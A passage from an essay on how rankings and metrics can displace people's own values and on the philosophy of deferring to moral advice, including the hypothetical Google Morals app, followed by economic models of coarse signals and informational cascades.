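For the 2007 report, Sauder and Espeland interviewed 140 law school administrators, faculty and staff, for 45 minutes on average. They also analysed application figures, spoke briefly to 92 prospective students at an admissions fair, and followed an online bulletin board for eight months. By the time their book came out, they had interviewed more than 200 people, according to Higher Ed Dive.

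The schools had clearly changed what they did, spending more on marketing to raise their scores in the magazine's reputation survey and more on scholarships for applicants who would improve the entering class's statistics. Many administrators doubted that this was money well spent. One dean had argued as a professor that the school should disregard the rankings completely, but as dean saw no choice but to think in terms of them. Nguyen accepts that this is a response to incentives. According to his summary of the book, most schools eventually abandoned their distinctive missions. The 2007 report also describes some resistance. One dean told each entering class to be proud that the school was in the bottom quartile, because it took chances on students and sent them into public service. The dean would worry that the school was doing something wrong if it ever rose out of the bottom tier.

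Sauder and Espeland estimated how rankings affected applicants, using the rankings from 1993 to 2003 and a statistical model that controlled for each school's own characteristics. Within the top 50, moving up one place brought a school 19 more applications on average and slightly raised the share of admitted students who enrolled. Applicants at the fair rated the influence of the rankings at 3.22 out of 5, ahead of guidebooks (3.01), friends (2.35) and parents (2.18).

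Applicants used the rankings, but this doesn't show that rank had replaced their own values. Many believed that employers cared about rank, and they had good reason to. In a survey of 221 law firm representatives that Sauder and Espeland cite, 72% said that the rankings affected how they saw a school. An applicant who just wanted a good job would therefore prefer the higher-ranked school. On the bulletin board, students asked one another how to weigh a scholarship from a lower-ranked school against a place at a higher-ranked one, and someone who makes that trade-off isn't letting rank dominate. The rankings' score of 3.22, barely above that of the guidebooks, doesn't suggest that rank dominated either.

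The better evidence of capture comes from staff who dealt with the results. One admissions officer recalled that people used to talk about whether a school was a good match, but now asked where it was rated. An administrator who looked after unhappy students said that some had chosen a top-ten school and "forgot all their other values that were operating". These are anecdotes from people who mostly disliked the rankings. But the second includes everything Nguyen describes, since the students had values of their own, a ranking replaced those values, and the students were unhappy afterwards.

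Capture would be easier to identify if no reward depended on the score. Nguyen takes such a case from *The Seductions of Quantification* (2016) by the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry. The United Nations' Human Development Index ranks countries by the quality of life they support. Merry reports that the committee behind the index published it with a long report on the many things that make up quality of life, and called the ranking a gross oversimplification. Readers largely ignored the report. Governments became very keen to move up the ranking, although doing so brought no concrete reward, and Nguyen concludes that the index had captured whole cultures of government.

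The example rules out money as the explanation. But a minister whose country has fallen behind its neighbour may face embarrassing headlines, and can work to improve its place while thinking the index foolish. The example is better evidence that warnings don't achieve much, since people used the committee's number even though the committee had explained in public what was wrong with it.

### When the schools stopped cooperating

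In November 2022 Yale Law School announced that it would stop taking part in the *US News* rankings. By 22 November, ten of the top 15 schools had withdrawn, according to TaxProf Blog's *Updated U.S. News Law School Rankings Boycott Scorecard*, though Chicago declined to join them. If the rankings had displaced law schools' own values, the boycott looked like a chance to restore them.

The boycott suggests that the leaders of these schools felt pressure from the rankings but had not adopted the rankings' standard as their own. One complaint, described in ABA Journal's *US News changes its rankings system amid boycotts*, was that the rankings pushed schools to spend financial aid on applicants with high scores rather than on those in most need. A dean could make that complaint only if she still had her own view of how aid should be spent. *US News* changed its method in response to the schools'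 concerns, but Yale's dean, Heather Gerken, stuck to her decision to boycott.

*U.S. News* kept ranking the law schools that boycotted it. Spivey Consulting's *U.S. News Significantly Reduces the Weight of LSAT/GRE & GPA* estimates that the magazine lost about 20% of its metrics to the boycott. It still published a full list, and gave less weight to test scores and grades. TaxProf Blog's *Law Schools That Boycotted The U.S. News Rankings* (2025) shows Yale and Stanford sharing first place in three successive editions, with most of the other leading boycotters still near the top. Yale fell to second in the 2026 edition. ABA Journal's *Stanford tops latest US News law school rankings* reports that 157 of the 198 accredited schools replied to the magazine.

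If an applicant took "best" to mean simply "highest in *US News*", her idea of a good law school would have changed when the magazine changed its weights. The new formula also qualifies Nguyen's claim that people can't tinker with such metrics. A group of famous schools acting together seems to have got this one changed, but no applicant could have done so.

Applicants did rely less on the list in 2023, but the ABA Journal article that TaxProf Blog quotes attributes this to *US News* not publishing until May, after many of them had accepted offers. The law professors Brian Frye and Christopher Ryan compared changes in each school's rank over a decade with changes in the academic credentials of its entering classes. They concluded that the rankings had already been "largely irrelevant" to prospective students for a decade and had recently become entirely so, according to Tipping the Scales'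 *Law School Rankings Have Little Impact on Applicants’ Choices, Study Finds*. In a passage quoted in Above the Law's *Students Just Don't Care About U.S. News Law School Rankings Anymore* (2024), they suggest that schools might therefore give the rankings less weight in their own decisions. If they are right, deans have been distorting their budgets to avoid a loss of students that wouldn't have happened.

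This is hard to reconcile with *Fear of Falling*, which found that applications rose and fell with rank. The two studies cover different years, though, and one counted applications while the other looked at enrolled students. Frye and Ryan's numbers could also be right and their conclusion wrong. Applicants might have absorbed a settled order of prestige, with Yale and Stanford at the top, and ignored small yearly changes. Credentials would then hardly respond to changes in rank, even if that order was the applicants' whole idea of a good school. To find out whether the boycott freed anyone from the rankings, a researcher would need to know why applicants said they chose their schools before and after 2022, which application figures can't show.

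### Borrowed values, weak wills and shared targets

Nguyen's complaint is about values that people stop adjusting, wherever those values came from. He accepts the objection that all values come from outside, since people learn what to care about from parents, teachers and friends. A friend taught him to hear the thrill of live improvisation in jazz, but he thinks she would have been disappointed if he still valued exactly what she did ten years later. Groups adapt their values too. Improvising comedians have learnt through many performances to accept and build on whatever a partner suggests, a rule that would work very badly in a philosophy seminar. This is a good reply to the objection, but it makes metrics less special than his examples suggest, because a child who never questions or adapts a fixed moral code could also be captured.

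Another objection is that many people want a metric to take over. They buy a Fitbit because they can't get themselves to exercise, or use the language app Duolingo because its points and levels keep them going. The game designer Jane McGonigal defends such schemes for turning monotonous tasks into fun. Schemes that help people do what they had already decided to do seem to increase autonomy. John Owens and Alan Cribb (2019) partly agree in an article on Fitbits. According to Nguyen, they hold that trackers may help people deliberate but can't give them the power to act on their decisions where social inequality stands in the way. Nguyen thinks trackers also damage deliberation.

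His main reply is that consenting to a value doesn't make it fit a person any better. She may have agreed to the step count knowing exactly how it would affect her, and still have an aim that leaves out most of what is good about exercise. He accepts that the trade can be worth making. For someone who would otherwise stay on the sofa it often will be, because an ill-fitting aim that gets her walking may do her more good than a well-fitting one she never acts on. The tailoring argument can't establish how common such people are.

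The third objection is that people need shared measures to act together. A campaign to cut carbon emissions or raise vaccination rates works better if everyone agrees on a precise target. Nguyen grants this too, and gives a slightly fictionalised example from his own university, where the humanities departments united against budget cuts. They agreed to push for 5% more faculty posts and, in the longer term, a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour. Nguyen would also have liked to push for creative work and a wider range of intellectual interests, but a changing set of representatives couldn't have tracked those from year to year.

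Nguyen calls this value swamping, in which people help to set a shared target that then comes to dominate their own reasoning. He doesn't count it as value capture, because no outsider imposed these targets. The details get lost because the group is so large, and this would happen even if everyone had a fair say. His answer is "value federalism". People could set carbon targets on the largest scale and leave fitness, music and family life to individuals or small groups, much as countries make some laws nationally and leave others to towns. They would use the large-scale targets only within the projects that need them.

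The donor's standard of a good charity is harder to place. Nguyen would have people weigh the benefits of coordination against the loss of local fit, and in his easy cases one clearly outweighs the other. Her giving is more personal than a carbon target. But unlike her taste in music, it can go badly wrong for other people, who may benefit more from an accurate standard than from one that suits her.

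## The case that a correct moral verdict is not enough

The donor's standard would be perfectly accurate if she took it from a source that was never wrong. Howell imagines such a source, an app called Google Morals. Its user types in a moral question, such as whether the pleasure of a steak outweighs the suffering of an animal, and reads the answer. The app was fiction when Howell wrote about it in 2012, but people now ask chatbots such questions. Using a phone to find every restaurant on a visit to New York seems fine, but someone who has to look up whether suffering is bad seems to lack something. Howell asks what that is, assuming that there are moral truths and that some people know them. Since the app is always right, its user can't be lacking the correct answer.

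### Facts, calculations and values

Howell is mainly concerned with people who believe the app's answer rather than just act on it. Still, he suspects that even acting on someone's word is worse in a moral matter than in choosing a shirt. How bad it seems to use the app also depends on what the user asks.

Sometimes a moral advisor knows more facts. A man may accept a friend's view that eating meat is wrong because she has studied which animals can suffer, or how meat markets respond when people stop buying. Howell calls this empirical deference and finds it mostly harmless. In other cases, the advisor works out what the person's own values imply. Suppose a woman's parents ask her whether they were good parents, and an honest answer would hurt them. She believes that she shouldn't lie and that she should honour her father and mother, so she asks her priest, who shares both values and has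 had more practice at weighing them. Howell calls this derivative deference and compares the priest to a calculator. It troubles him somewhat, and more so if she doesn't know which of her values the priest relied on. He is most troubled by foundational deference, in which someone asks what is right or wrong and takes on a value that she didn't hold before and that doesn't follow from any she did hold.

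The donor might sensibly ask a friend whether malaria nets reach the villages that need them, or whether someone who cares most about the worst off should fund nets or the hospice. But if she had to ask whether she owed strangers anything at all, she would seem to need more than information.

Distrust of the advisor can't explain all of this. Howell imagines someone with amnesia who finds out what she used to believe. She should obviously accept her former belief about her husband's name. But if she learns that she used to think abortion was wrong, it seems odd for her simply to take up that belief again. Nobody is trying to manipulate her, and any doubt about her past judgement would apply equally to her present judgement.

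### Knowing why

One answer is that the app's user knows what is right without understanding why. Alison Hills developed this view in a 2009 article, *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, in which she describes moral understanding as a set of six abilities. Suppose the donor asks Google Morals whether a charity was wrong to put a dying man's photograph on its posters without asking him, and the answer is yes. Let *p* be the claim that this was wrong and *q* the reason, that he never agreed to it. Let *p′* and *q′* be a similar claim and reason about a charity that published a patient's letters without asking her.

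| Someone who understands why *p* can | In the donor's case |
|---|---|
| follow another person's explanation of why *p* | see the point when a nurse explains it |
| explain why *p* in her own words | tell the charity's director what he did wrong |
| conclude *p* from *q* | hear that nobody asked the man, and conclude that the poster was wrong |
| conclude *p′* from *q′* | hear that nobody asked the patient, and conclude that publishing her letters was wrong |
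| give *q* as the explanation when told *p* | hear that the poster was wrong, and say that it was because nobody asked him |
| give *q′* as the explanation when told *p′* | hear that publishing the letters was wrong, and say why |

The donor learns *p* from a bare "yes" but gains none of these abilities. She may already have them, though then she had little need to ask. Without them, she can't tell whether the problem was the photograph, the man's illness, the fundraising, or the failure to ask him, so she won't know what to think of a poster whose subject did agree.

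She could ask the app again, but she would first have to notice that the new case raised a question. Someone who doesn't know what was wrong with the poster may see nothing to ask about in the letters. Howell similarly argues in a footnote that even someone who deferred on every moral matter would need a fairly sophisticated moral sense to recognise which matters were moral.

Hills concludes that mature adults have strong reasons not to rely on moral testimony, which is other people's word on moral questions. Altepeter, in *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*, quotes Hills's description of a virtuous person as "her own moral compass", rather than someone who merely has access to one. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, also discusses whether trusting such testimony damages a person's character.

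Sarah McGrath makes a related point about actions. She thinks a right action is worth less when someone does it because she believes it is right but doesn't understand why. McGrath also finds a puzzle for anyone who believes in moral facts. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* gives the example of a man who learns from a geography expert that Tartu is in Estonia. Nobody thinks he should have worked that out for himself, so if there are moral facts too, it is unclear why taking an expert's word on them seems any stranger. McGrath's explanation is partly that we can't check a moral expert's record without relying on our own moral reasoning. That may be a good reason to distrust a priest, but it doesn't apply to an app that everyone knows to be reliable.

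Philip Nickel also stresses understanding. According to Fileva's *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance* (2022), he traces part of the unease to the practice of holding people accountable for what they do.

Howell agrees that the app's user often lacks understanding, but he thinks this is only part of the problem. He describes Urkel, who has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions. Urkel asks Google whether causing unnecessary pain is bad, adds the "yes" to his theory, and can then justify his verdicts to anyone. Ursula can't explain her actions well or follow a complicated moral argument, but she reliably does the right thing and feels as she should about it. Ursula seems the better person, even though Urkel has most of what Hills asks for and she has little of it.

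One person may also be able to give understanding to another. A better app could add "because nobody asked him" to its answer. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can produce moral understanding if it is cooperative rather than mainly deferential, though Croce (2019), in *Moral Understanding, Testimony, and Moral Exemplarity*, describes the question as still in dispute. Fileva agrees with Howell that someone who has grasped the reasons is no longer deferring. Hills's complaint then applies to verdicts that come without reasons, or that people accept without thinking about the reasons, rather than to asking other people moral questions.

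### Howell's argument from virtue

Howell's own answer concerns character. Following the philosopher Julia Annas, he takes a virtue to be a reliable disposition to act and feel in certain ways. A generous person gives when she should, is glad to do it, and believes that people ought to give. Each of these strengthens the others. A belief from Google Morals comes without the disposition to give or the gladness in giving. Howell compares it to believing, on a critic's word, that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera. Someone can believe this and still feel nothing during the performance and not want to hear it again. Similarly, someone might learn from the app that strangers' needs matter as much as his own and still feel a selfish pang whenever he gives.

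Needing to ask a moral question can also reflect badly on a person's character. Having to ask whether suffering is wrong suggests that someone doesn't react to suffering as other people do, whereas having to ask the way from New York to Boston reveals nothing about their character. Even when someone's character is sound, deferring bypasses it. Howell's example is Gary, who distrusts his own intuitions and looks up every moral question in an app before he acts. If he gives money away because the app's answer was "yes", his gift shows that he is conscientious, which is a virtue, but it may not show that he is generous.

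A belief someone holds only on the app's authority also has few connections to her other beliefs. If she doesn't know why an early abortion is permissible, she may not be able to say whether infanticide is. She may also fail to notice that the reasons for her new belief undermine an old one. According to Howell, people reason morally by adjusting principles and particular judgements to fit one another, and it is hard to adjust a belief without knowing the reasons for it.

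A doctor who had to type every list of symptoms into a computer would have a similar problem, because he wouldn't be using the skill that patients go to doctors for. But Howell thinks morality demands more than a skill does, because virtue also depends on what a person wants. A tennis champion who would rather be shopping is no worse at tennis, but someone who would rather shop than save a drowning child isn't virtuous, even if she is a good swimmer.

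In *Towards Social Accounts of Testimonial Asymmetries*, Hazlett replies that Howell has shown only that deferring doesn't guarantee virtue. Sleeping and playing cribbage don't make people virtuous either, and nobody objects to them. Once the donor has learnt that the poster was wrong, she is free to ask why. If she never does, the fault is her lack of curiosity, not her belief in the answer. Hazlett also denies that being evidence of a failing makes an action bad. Leaving his car at the pub is evidence that he drank too much, but it is still the right thing to do.

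This counts against Howell's claim that deferring can frustrate the growth of virtue, since he doesn't show that people who accept a verdict stop looking for its reasons. It counts less against his claim about Gary, whose gift still wouldn't come from generosity even if he spent the following evening trying to become generous.

Hazlett adds that taking someone's word exercises abilities such as noticing when a speaker is insincere and telling reliable informants from frauds. But these abilities are valuable only when advisors are fallible, as real ones are, so a user who knew that Google Morals was always right would have no use for them. Sreenivasan (2023) goes further than Hazlett and argues that deferring on questions of virtue is in several respects easier to defend than deferring on moral questions in general.

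### Ordinary moral advice

Most moral advice is much less strange than Google Morals. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa 2012) describes Tom and Sara, who are planning a wedding. Sara's parents have offered to cover less than half the cost. The couple ask a friend whose judgement they trust whether it would be fair to ask Tom's parents, who are richer, for more. They may already know that Tom's parents would be happy to pay, but they want to know whether it would be reasonable to ask. That is a moral question, and nobody would think less of them for taking their friend's word on it.

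Sliwa gives two reasons for seeking such advice. The couple's judgement may be biased because, unlike their friend, they have money at stake. The friend may also be better at telling fair from unfair, as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays. Sliwa suggests that someone who grew up with many siblings may have had more practice at judging fairness than an only child. A man who firmly opposes sexism may still have good reason to trust a female friend's judgement about whether a particular remark was sexist.

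Hills would say that the couple are taking their friend's advice as a guide to their own thinking, rather than simply believing it. Sliwa disagrees with where Hills draws this distinction. If the couple are biased, it may be better for them not to think further, because they may argue themselves back to the answer that saves them money. This is one of Sliwa's best points, because Hills's recommendation assumes that more reflection brings people closer to the truth, and people with something to gain are a fairly common exception.

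Sliwa thinks the disturbing examples have other explanations. In one, a man sees a child drowning, can't decide whether the child's life is worth more than his new suit, and phones a friend to find out. It is appalling that he needs to ask, but since he does, phoning is the best thing he can do, much as a severely colour-blind person should ask someone else about colours. In another, a woman takes every hard decision to her mother so that she will have someone to blame.

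Sliwa's remaining explanation is controversy. Hills's best-known example is Eleanor, who enjoys meat, realises that eating it raises moral issues, and believes a trustworthy friend who tells her it is wrong. Sliwa points out that another equally trustworthy friend might have told Eleanor the opposite. Likewise, if experts disagree about whether a painting is a Monet, its owner can't settle the matter by picking one of them.

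Fileva asks which moral questions are left if having to ask an easy one shows ignorance and the answer to a controversial one can't be relied on. The wedding question seems to be neither easy nor controversial. Decent people could find it hard, but there are no opposing schools of thought on who should pay for the flowers. Many everyday moral questions are probably like this.

Google Morals is a harder test for Sliwa's explanation. If Eleanor asked an app that she knew to be right about meat, the disagreement among her friends would no longer matter. Her ignorance is nothing to be ashamed of, and she wants to do the right thing. On Sliwa's account, there should then be nothing wrong with relying on the app, so anyone who still feels uneasy about Eleanor needs a different explanation for that unease. Sliwa could say that the unease is a mistake, carried over from real life, where such apps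 don't exist.

Sliwa also responds to McGrath's point about actions. She thinks that someone who asks for advice because she wants to do the right thing, and because she sees that another person is more likely to know what that is, already acts for a good reason and understands it. If her later action deserves less than full credit, that is because of her ignorance, not the advice. Sliwa also finds the question of credit a bit fussy, since nobody asks whether a weak swimmer earned full moral credit for shouting to a friend to jump in and save a child.

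### Who bears the risk

In *A defense of moral deference*, David Enoch (2014) shifts attention from the person who defers to the people her actions affect. He starts from the principle that, other things being equal, one must minimise the risk of acting wrongly. If someone else judges a moral question more reliably, and one has good reason to think so, relying on one's own view raises that risk, so one should defer. Enoch concludes that deferring to a moral expert is sometimes morally required and can even be admirable.

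Suppose a voter judges correctly six times in ten whether a war is just, and has a friend who judges correctly eight times in ten. If the voter follows her own view, she will be wrong twice as often as if she deferred to her friend. She gains the satisfaction of having thought for herself, while other people suffer from the extra mistakes. Even if deferring would leave her with less understanding or virtue, it is hard to see how her moral development could justify a greater risk of bombing innocent people.

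Enoch accepts that something is fishy about moral deference. As Fileva reports, he thinks people want a moral judgement to be an emotional achievement as well as an intellectual one, so that someone who judges an act unjust responds to whatever makes it unjust. This is close to what Howell says about virtue, but Enoch thinks this wish rarely gives anyone a good enough reason to refuse to defer.

Fileva accepts Enoch's point about high stakes and defends a weaker position, that there is a presumption against letting someone else do one's moral reasoning, which good reasons can defeat. She sees no similar presumption against letting a friend work out a restaurant tip. She also rejects most of the usual explanations for this presumption. She argues that a lack of understanding can't be what makes a moral belief improper, because people often trust their own intuitions without being able to explain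 them, as they do in trolley problems. A lack of feeling can't be the explanation either, because people judge a distant calamity to be terrible without feeling much, and nobody objects to that.

Fileva's explanation is that Western societies treat morality as everybody's business. She thinks a community is more likely to find moral truths if everyone contributes arguments and intuitions, whereas physicists don't improve their theories by consulting the whole population. If people habitually deferred to a moral authority, those contributions would be lost, and the authority might be selfish or not wise enough. Hazlett also gives a social explanation. He imagines people who defer about the morality of wars as readily as others defer about football results. Everyone would agree wherever the experts did, so if the experts were wrong, few people would be left to point it out.

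These are good reasons for a society not to rely on fallible moral authorities, but they have little force against an infallible app, which wouldn't need correcting. But Fileva also appeals to dignity, quoting the butler Stevens from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*. Stevens trusted his employer's judgement all his working life. The employer proved misguided, and Stevens reflects that he can't even say he made his own mistakes. With better advice he would have avoided the mistakes, but he would still have lived by another man's judgement.

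### What people think of those who defer

Much of this debate starts from examples of moral deference that seem fishy to philosophers. Brick (2024), in *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity*, tested whether other people share this reaction and what might explain it. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen had suggested that moral deference seems wrong because it conflicts with being true to oneself.

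In the first experiment, 451 people in the United States read one of two stories about Eleanor. In both, a reliable friend tells her that eating meat is wrong and she becomes a vegetarian. In one version she thinks the matter through first, and in the other she simply believes her friend. Participants rated how they felt about her from 1 (very negatively) to 5 (very positively), and how far they agreed that she was being true to herself, also out of 5. The Eleanor who thought for herself scored 3.60 for feelings and 3.82 for being true to herself, compared with 2.86 and 2.50 for the Eleanor who deferred.

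The second experiment had about 900 participants and used scales from 1 to 7. It added two stories in which Eleanor asks how to cook meat and her friend recommends a searing pan.

| Eleanor's question and response | Feelings about her | True to herself |
|---|---|---|
| Morality of meat, thinks it through | 4.81 | 5.09 |
| Morality of meat, defers | 4.11 | 3.59 |
| Cooking meat, looks into it | 4.94 | 5.60 |
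| Cooking meat, defers | 4.94 | 4.85 |

Participants liked Eleanor less if she deferred about morality, but deferring about cooking made no difference to how they felt about her. In both experiments, Brick's statistical analysis linked most of this drop in liking to participants' belief that she wasn't being true to herself.

On average, participants felt only slightly negative about the Eleanor who deferred on morality in the first experiment, and almost exactly neutral about her in the second. The wording may also have exaggerated the contrast with cooking. In the moral story, Eleanor asks her friend "rather than thinking further", a phrase missing from the cooking story, so some participants may have disliked her for being lazy. And since participants gave both ratings after reading the same story, those who disliked her for reasons unrelated to authenticity may also have rated her as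 less authentic.

Brick notes that the experiments used a narrow range of cases and don't settle whether the reaction is justified. Mogensen doubts that the ideal of authenticity survives scrutiny, so he thinks his explanation helps the defenders of deference. Participants may also have suspected Eleanor of passing off her friend's opinion as her own. That would be a fault, but people can take moral advice without pretending they thought of it themselves.

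### Socrates and the sign

Socrates had something a little like Google Morals. In Plato's *Apology*, he tells the jury that since childhood a divine voice or sign has come to him when he is about to do something he shouldn't. It was a very coarse signal, since it either came or didn't. It only ever held him back, and it came without reasons.

The sign had kept Socrates out of politics. He tells the jury that it was right to do so, because if he had entered politics he would have died long ago and done nobody any good. So in this case he could supply the missing reason himself. On the day of his trial, the sign didn't come when he left home or during his speech, although in the past it had often stopped him mid-sentence. He concludes from its absence that his death sentence is probably a good thing.

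Gregory Vlastos, in *Socrates, Ironist and Moral Philosopher* (1991), holds that the sign could never compete with Socrates' reason, because Socrates needed reason to interpret it. Vlastos cites the *Crito*, where Socrates says that he follows only the argument that seems best to him on reflection. The inference from the sign's silence fits this reading, since Socrates needed a good deal of reasoning to get from the absence of a warning to a view about death.

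Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith, in *Plato's Socrates* (1994), think Socrates' divine sign could overrule a conclusion he had reasoned his way to, and that he was rational to let it. He had long experience of the sign and strong reason to think it reliable. So when it opposed his plan, the argument that seemed best to him could be the one for stopping, even before he knew what was wrong with the plan. Sliwa and Enoch make essentially the same case for following a better judge.

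If Brickhouse and Smith are right, Socrates, a famously independent thinker, regularly deferred to a divine sign whose verdicts came without reasons. This doesn't seem to have dulled his interest in reasons, which supports Hazlett's claim that people can accept a verdict and then look for its grounds. But the sign only stopped him from doing things, so he still had to think for himself about what courage was and how he ought to live, questions that Google Morals would have answered for him.

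### Right action, or someone who sees why it is right

The two sides agree about more than their examples suggest. Howell thinks people should often defer, and Enoch thinks something is missing when they do. If the donor faced an important choice and could consult a much better judge, Howell and Enoch could easily give the donor the same advice.

They differ over what the donor still has reason to want once she has done the right thing. If moral judgement exists only to make sure that people treat one another properly, an infallible app would be enough, because the families who sleep under her nets are equally safe whether she understood why she should help them or just followed the app. For Hills and Howell, it also matters what sort of person she is, and she could give to the right charities all her life without seeing for herself why any of those families mattered.

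Someone who cares about both aims will sometimes have to choose between them. The donor is unlikely to become a good moral judge without practice, and while she is learning she will make mistakes that the app wouldn't. Howell can say that her judgement is worth developing, but Enoch can ask why other people should suffer for her mistakes. She could avoid some of the conflict by forming her own view first and then acting on the app's answer, but this works only if a view can count as moral judgement without guiding what she does.

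## What is lost when a signal says only good or bad

Much of the advice discussed so far, whether from a rating site, a friend or Google Morals, was only a verdict. Some of the trouble with such advice may come from how little information it contains, rather than from deference itself. Statisticians and economists have studied how much people lose when they get a yes or no instead of a detailed report, both when one person decides alone and when members of a group watch each other.

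### A tick and the score behind it

In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) counts source A as more informative than source B if a person could achieve with A anything she could achieve with B, whatever decision she faced. The rating site works out each tick from a score, so a donor who knew the score could work out the tick herself and do what she would have done with it. The score can therefore never serve her worse than the tick. The same would be true if a careless clerk sometimes gave a tick to the wrong charity, because she could imitate his mistakes too.

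The converse is also part of Blackwell's theorem. If A is at least as good as B for every possible decision, someone with only A could produce B from it by discarding information or adding noise. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* states the result for people who revise their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

How much the donor loses with only the tick to go on depends on her decision, so it can't be worked out from the theorem alone. Suppose, generously, that the site's score measures the good a gift does, and that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The donor has one charity in mind but could give to the hospice instead, and she knows how much good a gift to the hospice does on the same scale. The table gives the average good her gift does if she chooses as well as she can with what she knows.

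| Worth of a gift to the hospice | No signal | Tick (70 or more) | Exact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 50 | 54.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 60.5 | 62.5 |
| 70 | 70 | 74.5 | 74.5 |
| 90 | 90 | 90 | 90.5 |

If the hospice is worth 70, the site draws its line exactly where she would, so she gains nothing from seeing the score as well as the tick. If the hospice is worth 30, the tick is useless to her. Charities without a tick still average 35, so she would give to the charity either way, even though those below 30 are worse than the hospice. The tick is also useless if the hospice is worth 90, because charities with a tick average only 85 and she would give to the hospice either way.

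She loses more when she has to choose among charities that all have ticks. If there are two, she gets an average score of 85 by picking one at random and 90 by picking the one with the higher score. Similarly, the friend who was right 80% of the time would be more useful if he said when he was only guessing.

An exact score doesn't help a donor much if she and the scorer want different things. Suppose she cares almost entirely about helping the poorest people, while a friend rates charities by giving equal weight to how many people they help and how poor those people are. His "no" to a small leprosy clinic doesn't help her much, and neither would "41 out of 100". But if he told her that the clinic treats 60 people a year, all of them destitute, she could apply her own weights. The facts behind a verdict are therefore useful to more people than the verdict itself, which mostly helps those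 who share the speaker's aims.

Blackwell's comparison cannot rank many pairs of signals, such as a charity's spending score and the "yes" of a friend who has visited it, because neither can be produced from the other. The theorem also assumes that the donor uses the signal as well as possible. Dawes's admissions committee had more information than his three numbers, but predicted worse. A donor who received twelve pages of figures might likewise judge a charity less accurately than if she had received a simpler signal.

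### What a bare verdict leaves out

In Wentworth's broccoli example, the claim about cholesterol raises questions for him that "good for you" doesn't. He also wonders whether people would make the cholesterol claim even if it weren't true, how big the effect is, how much broccoli it takes, and whether the people studied added the broccoli to their usual food or replaced something with it.

He could still ask most of these questions about the verdict if he thought of them. Someone who hears "good for you" can ask "good in what way?" and may get a full answer. Blackwell's theorem describes a different loss, in which the donor who sees only a tick can't recover the score, however hard she thinks.

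One reader replied to Wentworth that the two sentences mean different things. "Good for you" covers many possible benefits and implies that they outweigh any harm, while the cholesterol claim covers a single benefit and leaves the listener to weigh it against any harm. That seems right, so the verdict isn't simply a cruder version of the fact. Someone who wants to be healthy and trusts the speaker to have weighed everything may even learn more from the verdict. Another reader pointed out that a verdict is little help with trade-offs. If broccoli and an extra hour of sleep are both good for you, knowing that doesn't help you choose which to give up on a busy evening.

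Someone else's verdict is also hard to revise without the reasons behind it. Suppose the friend told the donor last year that a certain net charity was good, and she now reads that mosquitoes in the region have become resistant to the usual insecticide. If he liked the charity because its nets were cheap, the news counts against it. If he liked it because it had switched to a newer insecticide, the news makes it look better relative to its rivals. He may also have already taken the resistance into account, so adjusting for it again would count it twice. Knowing only that he called the charity "good", she can't tell whether to raise her opinion of it, lower it, or leave it unchanged.

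She will have similar trouble applying the verdict to anything new, such as the charity's plan to start digging wells. Hills made much the same point about moral verdicts. The donor can ask the friend again, and if he is reachable and follows the subject, a bare "yes" does her little harm because he revises it for her. It does more harm when it comes from a label, or from a friend who has stopped paying attention, and she gets no warning that it is out of date.

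### Advisors with something to gain

The donor might ask the friend for an exact figure instead of a yes or no. But if his interests differ from hers, he may not be able to give one she can believe. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies an advisor who knows something the listener doesn't, can say anything without penalty, and wants her to act a little differently from how she would choose to.

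Suppose the charity deserves somewhere between $0 and $100 of the donor's money, with every amount equally likely beforehand. She wants to give exactly what it deserves. The friend knows that amount, but he sits on the charity's board and would like her to give $5 more. If she believed whatever figure he named, he would add $5. If she subtracted $5 to correct for this, he would add $10, and so on, so she could not rely on any exact figure he gave.

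Rough categories can still be reliable when the friend wants her to give somewhat more than the charity deserves. He might call the charity's claim on her weak, moderate or strong, with both of them understanding "weak" to mean up to $13.33, "moderate" from there to $46.67, and "strong" from there to $100. She gives the midpoint of the range he names, which is $6.67, $30 or $73.33. Suppose the charity deserves $12 and he would like her to give $17. He will truthfully say "weak", because that gets $6.67, about $10 less than he wants, while "moderate" would get $30, which is $13 more than he wants.

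Each boundary between ranges must be at an amount where the friend doesn't mind which of the two words he uses. At $13.33 he would like her to give $18.33, which is equally far from $6.67 and $30. For this to hold at every boundary, each range must be $20 wider than the one below it, which is four times his $5 bias. If his bias is a share *b* of the $100, *N* ranges fit only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. With *b* = 0.05, three ranges fit (12 × 0.05 = 0.6) but four don't (24 × 0.05 = 1.2). Once *b* reaches 0.25, even two don't fit, and she can learn nothing from what he says.

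The three words still remove about 81% of the average squared error that she would make if she heard nothing and always gave $50. But he can't convey more than this, and the two of them might do worse, because if she expects him to babble and ignores him, he has no reason to choose his words carefully. The exact numbers depend on the even spread of possible amounts and on the model's measure of error, though Crawford and Sobel show under much broader assumptions that the advisor reports only a range.

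Here the coarseness results from the conflict of interest, so if she asked the friend for more detail, she couldn't trust it. She would do better to ask for something she can check, such as the charity's accounts, or to ask somebody who isn't on the board. The model doesn't apply in the same way to the site's tick, since the site's staff work from accounts that other people can inspect.

### When people see only what others chose

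People also pass on verdicts, often without the reasons for them. Wentworth describes how Alice hears that broccoli is good for you and, out of kindness, tells Bob, who then tells someone else. The claim spreads equally well whether or not broccoli has any benefit. He adds that claims about unpleasant things may spread more easily, because Bob reasons that Alice is unlikely to be eating broccoli for the taste.

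Alice and Bob were arguably careless, but something similar can happen to people who reason perfectly. Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* independently showed this in 1992.

At a hypothetical charity fair, donors come one at a time to the stall of a new charity. The charity is as likely to be good as bad, and each donor wants to give only if it is good. Each has one piece of private evidence that is right two times in three, and can see whether earlier donors gave, but not why.

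The first donor has only her own evidence, so she follows it. The next donor can work out what her evidence was. If his own evidence agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it doesn't, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin.

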